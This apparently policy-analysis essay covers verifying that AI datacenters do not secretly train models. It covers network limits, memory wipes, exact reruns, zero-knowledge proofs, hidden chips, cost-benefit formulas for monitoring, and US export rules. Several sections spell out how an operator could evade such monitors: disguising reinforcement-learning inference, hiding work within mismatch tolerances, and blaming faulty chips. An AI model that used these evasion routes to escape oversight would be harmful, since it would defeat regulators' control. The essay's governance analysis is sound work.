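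Dividing control between governments protects their secrets from each other, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. A reader of *Is it Actually a Deal?* observed that any plan with safeguards has a similar version without them that suits those in charge better. Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to stop the other from hiding a training run, but little reason to stop the other from reading its own citizens' conversations, and they could agree to drop zero retention. To protect users, some of the control would have to go to bodies with a duty to them, such as courts or privacy regulators. Even if engineers build a system that needs three keys, they can't ensure that the keyholders stay independent of one another.

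The same critique argues that Plan A describes in detail how governments would detect forbidden work but barely explains how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode, the two presidents simply bargain and threaten each other until China gives way. This is less of a problem within a single country, where a legislature can define the offence and a judge can overrule the regulator.

Shutdown powers also differ in how easily a government can abuse them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes a switch that stops everyone's chips from one that lets its owner stop an opponent's chips and keep its own running. He considers the general switch a big improvement because whoever uses it suffers too. A regulator with a separate switch for each company would have the more dangerous, selective kind. It could threaten to shut Northfield down over a political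 dispute, and if it never carried out the threat, courts would have little to review. Monitors that can only report avoid this danger, though a government could still use their reports to pressure a company.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objected that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that free countries remain free despite greater intrusions, such as income tax reporting and drug laws. That is a fair reply to the word "authoritarian", but it is less help in deciding whether to add another intrusion, and Mowshowitz would like to roll back many of the existing ones.

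### From datacenter chips to home computers

Alexander's main defence of Plan A is that ordinary people would hardly notice the rules. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, and phones and laptops contain no comparable chip. Linking many weaker chips works badly. The largest training run spread over separate locations has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

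Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares the rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies record each sale, and a month's supply still costs $14. The system causes paperwork and occasional shortages but has not created a police state. Alexander also notes that the Trump administration introduced customer checks for some chip sales in January 2026 and hardly anyone protested.

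The comparison with drug regulation works well for rules about who owns chips but less well for continuous monitoring, because a pharmacy's records show who bought a drug, while a tap can capture what someone said. Alexander also acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. Enforcement stays mild when the regulated item is made in a few factories and has few users outside them, and critics doubt that AI chips will continue to meet those conditions.

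Plan A itself gives critics of continuous monitoring some grounds for concern. Alexander expects production of consumer hardware to reach about twice today's level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. If it were on course to do so, governments might have to cap production or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. A redesign would be awkward because graphics and AI rely on much the same arithmetic. To prevent training, a home computer would have to be worse at that arithmetic or check what its owner was running. Old datacenter hardware also becomes cheap enough for hobbyists, so a rule that tracked each chip could eventually apply to chips in people's homes.

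More efficient training adds to the pressure to monitor smaller runs. Even at the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about one chip nine years from now. A regulator could keep raising its threshold to monitor only the largest runs, but would then have to accept that anyone could train models it once considered dangerous. Better monitors cannot remove that choice. Alexander concedes in *Introducing Plan A* that completely stopping these efficiency gains might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan instead tries to finish its work within a few decades. A legislature could set an expiry date for monitoring, though a later legislature could extend it.

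Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. Datacenter monitoring cannot cover a model running on private machines. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter calling for wider adoption of open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August (Tim Scott, 2026). The letter was about open weights rather than monitoring, and some of the signatories profit when more people run models. It still shows that some of the largest companies in the industry would oppose a regime covering every use of AI.

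Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom" but says it would apply to the companies that release the models, so nobody would search private computers. In return, developers would have to publish their research so that others could build comparable models. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication rule. Northfield's regulator would need neither the ban nor the publication rule, since a licence for one company's chips does not depend on what other people run at home.

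### Whether the danger justifies the equipment

Mowshowitz thinks much of the dispute depends on whether AI far more capable than people is likely soon, and that anyone who thinks it isn't should reject Plan A because its drawbacks are real. Naam favours third-party audits for now, but says evidence that AI was improving explosively and might escape control would change the calculation. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, would not give new institutions so much power without a very clear understanding of the risks and the solutions.

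Better monitors would not resolve that disagreement, but the disagreement matters less for narrow rules. A regulator might want to enforce Northfield's licence for ordinary reasons, such as preventing cyberattacks, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The more a monitor can see and the more machines it covers, the greater the danger has to be to justify it.

Buterin suggests that sceptics and worriers agree in advance on events that would make both more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Sceptics could accept because they expect the events never to happen, and worriers because they expect them to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, since people have ignored supposed red lines before. A legislature could make it more binding by writing the triggers into law. But the training run responsible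 might have ended long before unemployment reached 25%, and a regulator could not start monitoring then if nobody had designed the monitors.

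## How much forbidden use could still escape detection

Engineers have built small prototypes of several monitors, so we can roughly estimate what the monitors would miss. Northfield's licence is a demanding test because it lets the company run models on its 20,000 chips but never train one, and the same chips can do both. The equipment would slow training or raise the chance of catching it, but would not make it physically impossible. A hundredfold slowdown would effectively ban training by stretching a three-month run to 25 years, but a patient operator might accept a tenfold slowdown, which would stretch the run to two and a half years.

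Most of the figures come from tests on a handful of chips, or from extrapolating from those tests, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Slower connections

Machines that train a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, whereas machines that only serve it exchange little more than questions and answers. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, an update comes to one terabyte. If a regulator let each rack send 10 megabytes per second, one update would take

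10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, the machines exchange an update every few seconds.

In July 2026, MIRI measured the traffic between two machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Of the inference tasks, generating images came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. An alarm set at that limit distinguished training from inference. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading approved models.

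MIRI calculated the data rates for a model of realistic size but did not measure them. It estimated that a group of machines training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 would have to exchange roughly 10^11 bytes per second, while a group serving it would need about 10^6. The ratio is about 100,000 to one, the same as in the small experiment.

An operator could try to get under the limit with low-communication training, a family of published methods that reduce how much data the machines exchange. When MIRI tested a basic version, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm. More advanced methods might do better. Extrapolating from a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way suggests that a trillion-parameter model might train only about ten times more slowly at 10 megabytes per second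 per rack. But the smaller model's training run used 20 groups of machines, and a large datacenter would need thousands, so the slowdown could be much greater.

MIRI's monitor also ran as software on the operator's own machines, which MIRI calls "trivially spoofable". Moving the limit to separate network hardware that the regulator controls would address false reports, and Amodo has prototyped such a limiter. This change would not address reinforcement learning, which MIRI did not test.

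In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considers reinforcement learning the main weakness of these limits. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which needs little communication. A developer could disguise this inference as ordinary use at a monitored site and update the model on a much smaller number of hidden chips. Clymer concludes that the verification prototypes of the time would hardly slow such training.

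### Erasing the machines' memory

The regulator could make Northfield erase its machines regularly and reload only approved models. A slow connection would then matter more, because Northfield could not keep a secret model on its machines from one week to the next.

The difficulty is proving that the machines' memory is empty. In the method that Amodo tested, the verifier sends a random starting number, and the machine fills its memory with values computed from it. The verifier then asks for the values at randomly chosen places and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept a secret model in part of its memory would have to recompute the missing values, which would take longer than the time allowed.

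Amodo first demonstrated this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then ran tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. A simple version would have needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, but dividing the memory into small blocks made the filling much faster. Amodo scaled up those results to estimate that a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. This estimate replaced an earlier one that left out part of the security requirement.

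The 43-minute figure excludes the storage drives, which are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160, so filling it took about 95 minutes. Filling fifteen terabytes at that speed would take roughly 24 hours, which is the source of Amodo's widely repeated figure of a day. Nobody has measured a wipe that long. If the system had fifteen such drives and could fill them all at once, the time might fall to 95 minutes.

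Drives also have spare capacity that a computer cannot normally reach, which might leave more than 100 terabytes untouched in a full rack. That would be a serious gap, because a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. Operators could avoid it by keeping the drives outside the racks and loading approved models from a separate store that the regulator monitors. Amodo lists such layouts as future work.

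Wiping for 43 minutes a day would take up about 3% of Northfield's serving time. A daily wipe would also interrupt the transfer of a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes per second. But smaller models would finish transferring between wipes, so Clymer wants a wipe every few minutes, and no one has come close to wiping a full-sized machine that often.

### Running answers again

Recomputation adds much less overhead for an honest operator than wiping does. Recording how many requests the chips processed together adds almost none, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The AI company Thinking Machines has put the overhead of software that makes this record unnecessary at about 5%, and DeepSeek describes the overhead of its own such software as minimal.

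The verifier needs machines too. If it used a different kind of chip and each rerun took ten times as long as the original, checking 0.1% of Northfield's answers would take about 200 chips, equal to 1% of the site's chips, instead of 20.

These costs are low enough that accuracy matters more than cost. Clymer reports that existing prototypes tolerated mismatches in about 1% of output, because honest reruns did not always agree, and an operator could hide forbidden work within that 1%. Clymer wants the figure below 0.01%. With exact reruns, a regulator would need to check only 30,000 randomly chosen answers to establish this. If they all matched, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of all answers were false.

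The statistics cover only the traffic in the sample. It is still uncertain whether the taps would capture everything that left the machines, and whether exact reruns would work at the scale of a commercial service whose operator is trying to cheat.

A matching answer also does not prove that the program was doing inference, since a training program can give repeatable results too. Northfield's regulator can solve this by listing approved models and software and treating anything else as a breach. But a rival state might refuse to reveal its software, and even a domestic company may change its code every day.

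Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a check that doesn't require reading the code. The operator divides its traffic into pairs, each with an input and the output it produced. The verifier then limits the size of each input and output, and the amount of computation between them. Everything else the computation uses, such as the model, has to come from a version the operator committed to in advance.

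Inference fits easily within such limits. A very long question of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much input. An operator could try to divide the training into small steps, but each step needs the current state of the model, which for a leading model might be 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the question. These numbers are estimates by one of the proposal's co-authors, not results from a working site, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still leave a clear difference between training and inference.

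### Proving answers without revealing them

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs seemed too slow to replace the sealed room. As late as July 2026, proving an output took over a million times as long as computing it in experiments on very small models.

That figure is out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on a model with 400 billion parameters, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

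Random sampling makes the remaining computation manageable. Suppose Northfield sets aside 20 of its 20,000 chips for proofs and handles 1.7 billion requests a day.

| Cost of a proof, compared with the original computation | Requests proved per day | False answers needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 94 times | About 18,000 | About 280,000 |
| 1 million times | About 2 | About 3 billion |

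Even in the second row, an operator that used a tenth of its answers to disguise forbidden work would probably be caught within a month, because three billion answers are about 6% of what Northfield produces in that time. But the million-fold figure covered one token at a time, and some specialists warned that proving the whole conversation behind each token could multiply the computation by another 10,000. Others disputed this. FlashProve's figures already include requests of up to 1,024 tokens, though many real conversations are longer.

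Longer proofs are possible with some loss of secrecy. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved conversations of up to 16,384 tokens on models with about 30 billion parameters. A proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. With 20 chips making proofs at that speed, Northfield would pass that number within a day. Sable therefore suits models that anyone can already download.

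Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the usual rounded decimals are awkward to prove. Sable's version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, though its versions of two other models scored less than two percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If Northfield served the original model and proved the whole-number version, the regulator would have to tolerate these differences, which would leave far more room for hidden messages than Clymer's 0.01%. To avoid the differences, Northfield would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

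By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a given text, and it cannot show that the model randomly sampled tokens as it was supposed to. Anthropic also does not promise that its running code exactly matches the protocol it proved secure, so a regulator would want outsiders to try to break the code for some time before relying on it.

Neither system shows what Northfield's other chips were doing, so even a perfect proof of every answer would not show whether the 3.4 million chip-hours that Northfield declared idle were really idle.

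### Three conditions, and whether anyone has met them

Clymer argues that any one of three measures would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms. At the time of writing, Clymer knew of no prototype that achieved any of them.

| Measure | Nearest evidence | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Account for more than 95% of the site's computation or memory | Amodo's memory tests use a related method | No |
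| Wipe memory every few minutes | Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes without drives | No |
| Reduce hidden messages in rerun output to less than 0.01% | Exact reruns on NVIDIA chips | Possible in principle, but not shown at a working site |

The accounting condition would be hard to meet even for an honest operator. Northfield declares that its chips were busy 76% of the time, and a chip serving a model often uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity because it waits for data. Northfield could fill the unused memory with random values and prove that they were still there, much as in a memory wipe, so that no secret model would fit. Proving that the arithmetic units had no spare time would require giving them pointless work, which would add to the electricity bill.

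The 95% target depends on how much computing power is hidden. Clymer assumes that about 5% of a country's computing power might escape monitoring, so reducing secret use of the monitored chips below 5% would bring little benefit. If a regulator could reduce the hidden share to 1%, it would have reason to ask for 99% at the monitored sites.

Clymer later became more hopeful, and added that developing such measures at short notice was feasible and that prototypes of some would probably appear within months. Exact recomputation looks closest to having one. But developers might eventually find ways around even successful measures. Clymer guesses this would take them at least a year, unless AI systems sped up the research. A regulator would therefore have to keep updating the measures, like antivirus software.

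### What the pilots can settle

The next useful evidence should come from attacks on complete systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's pilot of taps and recomputation, as well as a test site run by Lucid Computing, but reports no results from either. At Lucid's site, a government-funded team of attackers has technical authority over the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. That arrangement is valuable because the builders of a monitor have an interest in choosing tests it will pass.

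Both pilots use racks rather than whole datacenters. They could show whether the parts work together, how often an honest operator sets off an alarm, and how an attacker gets through. They are less able to show what happens when technicians replace hundreds of parts a week at a site with 20,000 chips.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what datacenters compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work (its summary assumes five). Devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's machines.

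Progress since then has only partly matched the faster end of that forecast. Within 17 months, researchers had made exact reruns practical and reduced the computation needed for proofs to less than a hundred times that of inference, but no one had fitted a whole datacenter with the devices. The Oxford timetable is for two rival states that also want to protect military secrets. A domestic regulator could move faster by buying equipment from a supplier it trusts, though it would still have to wait for the same tests.

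### Chips that nobody monitors

All these methods apply to sites the regulator knows about. *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate that the United States and China, acting together, could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in datacenters too large to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

The remaining 1.5% is still a lot, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 300,000 of them working together could complete 10^26 operations in about ten days. But the chips would belong to many owners and sit in many places, so no single violator is likely to have them all. In a branch of the Plan A scenario, a secret government project has the equivalent of 500,000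 H100s in 2029, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. The planners expect so small a share to keep the project slow.

Experience with export controls gives some reason to doubt that the tracking would work so well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Court documents and news investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of them. But smugglers hid these chips from American officials, not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could help find them if it joined an agreement. Clymer's more cautious assumption of 5% draws on the record of intelligence agencies, whose estimates of hidden weapons have typically been off by about 15%.

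The hidden share also determines how good the monitors need to be. Let h be the share of chips that nobody monitors, and s the factor by which equipment slows training on the rest. If violators used every chip for forbidden training, they would have at most the equivalent of this share of the total:

h + (1 − h) / s

| Hidden share of chips | Tenfold slowdown | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
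| 0.25% (secret project in Plan A) | 10% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1.5% (chips Plan A would not find) | 11% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% (Clymer's assumption) | 15% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 20% (Northfield with its warehouse) | 28% | 21% | 20% |

The formula overstates what violators would get, because slow, scattered machines cannot easily combine their work. But it also assumes that the slowdown applies to every kind of training, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning. Still, it shows where further effort would help most. When the slowdown is only tenfold, most undetected forbidden use happens at monitored sites unless more than about 9% of the chips are hidden. When the slowdown exceeds a hundredfold and 5% of the chips are hidden, better monitors make little difference, and the regulator would do better to look for the hidden chips.

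The last row shows why national averages can mislead a domestic regulator. Even if almost every other company is honest, the 5,000 chips in Northfield's warehouse are still a fifth of Northfield's capacity. Better taps at the declared site would not detect their use.

### When the same model needs fewer chips

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative as developers learned to train with less computation. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the 10^26 operations at which the California and New York laws apply. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, which Barnett's sources put between 3 and 60, a model that takes C operations today will take

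C / g^t

after t years. Suppose a legislature considers models dangerous if they take 10^26 operations to train today, and Northfield wants to train one in its warehouse.

| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Time on 5,000 hidden H100s | Operations needed if g = 10 | Time on 5,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 19 months | 10^26 | 19 months |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6 months | 10^25 | 8 weeks |
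| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 weeks | 10^24 | 6 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3 weeks | 10^23 | 14 hours |

If the threshold stays at 10^26, a developer will be able to train the same model after one year without reporting it. After three years at the slower rate, a run just under the threshold could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 operations today, 27 times the level the legislature chose. Lowering the threshold by a factor of three every year would keep it at the same level of ability, but the rule would cover more and more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists.

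Secret projects may benefit less than large companies from progress in algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader argued that limits on large datacenters would fail because researchers would probably find and publish a much more efficient way to learn. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so it would help a small hidden project much less than a large company. Neither offered data, and how long compute rules remain useful depends heavily on which of them is right. One person who worked on Plan A thinks heavy limits on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, even while algorithms kept improving.

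Northfield's licence forbids training of any size, so it has no threshold that could become outdated. The equipment that enforces it would still lose some of its usefulness. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, a hundredfold slowdown at the declared site offsets only about four years of progress, or two years if the computation needed falls tenfold each year.

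## When to presume compliance and when to monitor

A monitor can be worth installing even if it misses some forbidden work. Whether a regulator should require one depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator presumes compliance, it has to show that Northfield trained a model. Otherwise, Northfield has to show that it didn't, and any gap in the records for its 3.4 million idle hours counts against it.

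A regulator that presumes compliance will miss violations, while one that monitors everyone will make honest operators pay for equipment and give up some secrecy, and will falsely accuse a few of them. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the accuser because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. Licensing often puts the burden on the applicant. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, because wrongly refusing a medicine mainly causes delay and financial loss, while wrongly approving one can kill people. An AI datacenter operator is closer to the drug company, provided that the penalty for failing to prove compliance is a suspended licence and not a prison sentence.

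### Putting a price on the mistakes

A simple formula compares the two kinds of mistake. Monitoring an operator for a year pays when

d · p · H > M + f · (1 − p) · A

The terms are:

- p, the chance that the operator commits a violation that year
- d, the detection rate, or the chance that the monitor catches a violation if there is one
- H, the harm that catching it would prevent
- M, the cost of monitoring
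- f, the false-alarm rate, or the chance that the monitor accuses an operator that has done nothing wrong
- A, the cost of a false alarm, including the investigation and any interruption to service

The left side is the expected harm that monitoring prevents. The right side is the cost of monitoring plus the expected cost of false alarms. Suppose d is 0.95, H is $10 billion, M is $50 million, f is 0.02 and A is $100 million.

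| | p = 1% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $95 million | $47.5 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | Gain of $43 million | Loss of $4.5 million |

The two sides are equal when p is (M + fA) / (dH + fA), or about 0.55%. With these values, a regulator should monitor an operator if it thinks the operator's chance of cheating in a given year is above about 1 in 180.

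Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI datacenter, and the break-even point is sensitive to some of them. At $40,000 a chip, Northfield's 20,000 chips cost about $800 million, so the $50 million for monitoring is about 6% of the hardware's price. If monitoring cost 1%, as Cankaya would prefer, the break-even point would fall to about 0.1%. If monitoring still cost $50 million but a violation did only $1 billion of harm, the break-even point would rise to 5.5%.

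It is easy to overestimate d, which should count only violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If staff would have reported 40% of violations anyway, and the monitor catches 95% of the rest, d is 0.57 and the break-even point is 0.9%. The estimate of H can also be too high, because catching a training run after someone has copied the model elsewhere prevents much less harm than catching it in the first week.

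### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is deterrence. If monitoring deterred operators enough to cut p from 1% to 0.1%, a regulator that put 0.1% into the formula would find that monitoring prevents $9.5 million of harm for $52 million, and would remove the equipment. The chance of a violation would then return to 1%. The regulator should instead compare the expected harm without the monitor ($100 million) to the expected harm with it ($500,000, or 0.1% × 5% × $10 billion). If a monitor never catches anyone, that alone doesn't show whether it is deterring violations or is useless.

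Nobody knows p, the chance that a given operator commits a violation in a given year, and it would take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.5%, a regulator would need about 600 years of operation without a violation, added up across all operators. With ten large operators, that would take 60 years, and the regulator would have to be sure of noticing every violation. It therefore makes more sense to work out the break-even point first and then ask whether p could plausibly be higher. Volkswagen's diesel fraud suggests that a chance of 1 in 180 is not far-fetched for a large company under commercial pressure, though one famous case is not enough to estimate a rate.

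The formula is also hard to apply to irreversible harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement to restrict the scale of AI training because they think that building superintelligence too early could lead to human extinction. Even if H were only $10 trillion, monitoring would be worth its cost at any p above about 1 in 180,000. A regulator could not determine from any evidence whether the true chance was higher or lower than that. The same arithmetic would justify almost any intrusion, so people who disagree about monitoring on these grounds are disagreeing about H.

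The formula also leaves out users' loss of privacy and the risk that a government will abuse what it collects. People bear both every year, whether or not there is an alarm. At p = 1%, monitoring would still be worthwhile if a legislature valued these harms at less than $43 million a year for this one operator, but few critics of monitoring would accept that money can represent them.

### Why most alarms would be false

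With the values above, false alarms hardly affect whether monitoring is worthwhile, but they matter a great deal once an alarm has gone off. Suppose a regulator carries out 1,000 audits and 1% of the operators are violating the rules.

| | Operators | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| In violation | 10 | 9.5 (95%) |
| Compliant | 990 | 19.8 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 29.3 |

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 alarms (32%) are real, so an operator that has set off an alarm is about twice as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though the monitor is right about 98% of the time. A regulator that suspended licences because of an alarm alone would mostly punish companies that had followed the rules.

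A false-alarm rate of 2% a year is also very hard to achieve with a monitor that checks individual answers. If Northfield's regulator reruns 1.7 million answers a day, it makes about 620 million comparisons a year. If every mismatch counted as an alarm, honest answers could mismatch only about once in 30 billion comparisons. A regulator therefore has to tolerate some mismatches and act on their number or pattern.

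A second check removes most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. If both checks have the same error rates, 9 violators and 0.4 innocent operators would fail both, so about 96% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the second check would also wrongly clear about one violator in every 2,000 audits, and the errors are often not independent. For example, if a defective chip produced a wrong answer, every correct rerun will disagree with it.

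### Blaming a fault

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* says that numerical noise in AI outputs can give an operator "plausible deniability". If reruns are exact, Northfield can't explain a mismatch by saying that honest outputs vary, but it could still blame broken hardware.

An operator could plausibly blame mismatched answers on faulty hardware. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error. If AI chips fail at the same rate, Northfield has about 20 bad ones. They would produce about 1,700 of the 1.7 million answers that the regulator checks each day, and more if several chips work on each answer. Clymer wants mismatches below 0.01%, which is 170 answers a day. If a tenth of the bad chips' answers were wrong,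 Northfield would reach that limit without cheating.

The excuse is even more plausible at a site that has permission to train. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that rounding differences build up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different models. If a regulator repeats an entire training run and gets a different model, it can't tell from the mismatch whether the operator lied.

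Northfield would find it harder to blame errors on a customer's heavy workload, judging by an experiment by Alpay and Başaran. They tried to make a device miscalculate by overloading and heating it, with only an ordinary customer's access, and produced no silent errors. They conclude that the danger comes from the rare defective part or from someone with privileged access. Northfield has that access.

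A fault also cannot explain the result if the rerun reproduces a job exactly and the job turns out to be training. In that case, Northfield's chips worked correctly and the company broke its licence.

### Agreeing on the stages beforehand

An argument about whether a chip was broken could last longer than a training run. To prevent this, the regulator and the operators can settle in advance what follows an alarm, how long each stage lasts, and when the burden of proof moves. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers describes part of this approach in a study of how states could verify limits on AI research: automated reviews would do most of the work and call in people only when necessary. For Northfield, the stages might be:

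1. The sealed computers rerun the answer on a second system from a different supplier. If it now matches, the regulator's own equipment was at fault and the case is closed.
2. If it still does not match, Northfield has two days to identify the chips that produced the answer, test them on calculations with known results, and take any that fail out of service.
3. If the chips pass, or the mismatches continue after Northfield has replaced them, the regulator opens more records from the same machines and the same customer. From this point Northfield has to explain the mismatches.
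4. If it cannot, inspectors question the staff and compare the company's messages and power readings with the logs.
5. The regulator decides whether to suspend the licence, and Northfield can appeal to a court. To impose a fine, the regulator would have to prove an actual breach.

The stages rely on the fact that faults and fraud tend to leave different traces. A defective chip's errors follow that chip and stop when it is removed, while hidden messages can come from any chip and continue as long as someone has a use for them. The distinction is imperfect because some chips fail only when hot and would pass a test when cool. Northfield could also keep a few chips it knows are bad in service so that it can blame them for errors. This would be harder if Northfield had to test every chip regularly and submit hashes of the results, because it could not then make up a history of faults after the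 alarm. Alpay and Başaran designed this type of record for hardware measurements, and an outsider can audit it without trusting whoever made it.

Shifting the burden at the third stage is milder than the rule sport has accepted for doping, though it may seem harsh on an operator with a fault it can't find. Athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, and those who want a shorter ban for accidental contamination usually have to show how the substance got there. Anti-doping authorities adopted this rule because they could almost never prove intent, and a regulator facing unexplained mismatches would have much the same problem.

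### When a refusal counts as knowledge

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department reversed part of the burden of proof for datacenters abroad. American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop those rentals.

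A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign datacenter if it has "knowledge" that the datacenter provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS calculates from a chip's advertised speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 758 H100s, or 223 of NVIDIA's newer B300s. Linked datacenters count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

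That threshold is less than 4% of Northfield's declared chips, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. So BIS has to depend on what suppliers and datacenters know about their customers.

A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge has to obtain evidence of the datacenter's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the datacenter won't or can't provide enough information, the rule treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" (quoted in National Law Review). The supplier then has to resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence, which BIS considers case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers can't treat missing customer information as a sign that they don't need a licence.

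The presumption concerns what the supplier knew. The datacenter stops receiving chips without a trial, and BIS does not have to find that it did anything wrong. This lets the government pressure a foreign company through a supplier it can easily reach.

The duties continue after delivery:

| Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Supplier of chips or servers | Keep records of the datacenter's customer checks, and tell buyers who receive chips without a licence that a later change of use needs approval |
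| Operator that starts serving restricted companies above the threshold | Obtain a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips |
| Operator that was already serving them | Obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions |
| Supplier of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Obtain a licence for any buyer, or report monthly if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States |

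The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the chips must do nothing else for the restricted customer, the system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it, because another passage in BIS's explanation appears to give such operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

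The rule would not cover datacenters in the United States, including Northfield's, because their chips have not been exported. But a domestic regulator could use the same mechanism and treat a refusal to account for idle hours as a reason to suspend the licence.

### What the presumption can and cannot catch

A refusal to share customer information is impossible to miss, like a refusal to install a monitor. The penalties also grow with the size of the sale, since civil fines for export violations can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (Mondaq, 2026). At $40,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $30 million, so the maximum fine would be about $60 million, far more than the American AI safety laws allow for a single violation. A supplier cannot gain more than the price of the chips, so a 50% chance of the maximum fine should be enough to deter it.

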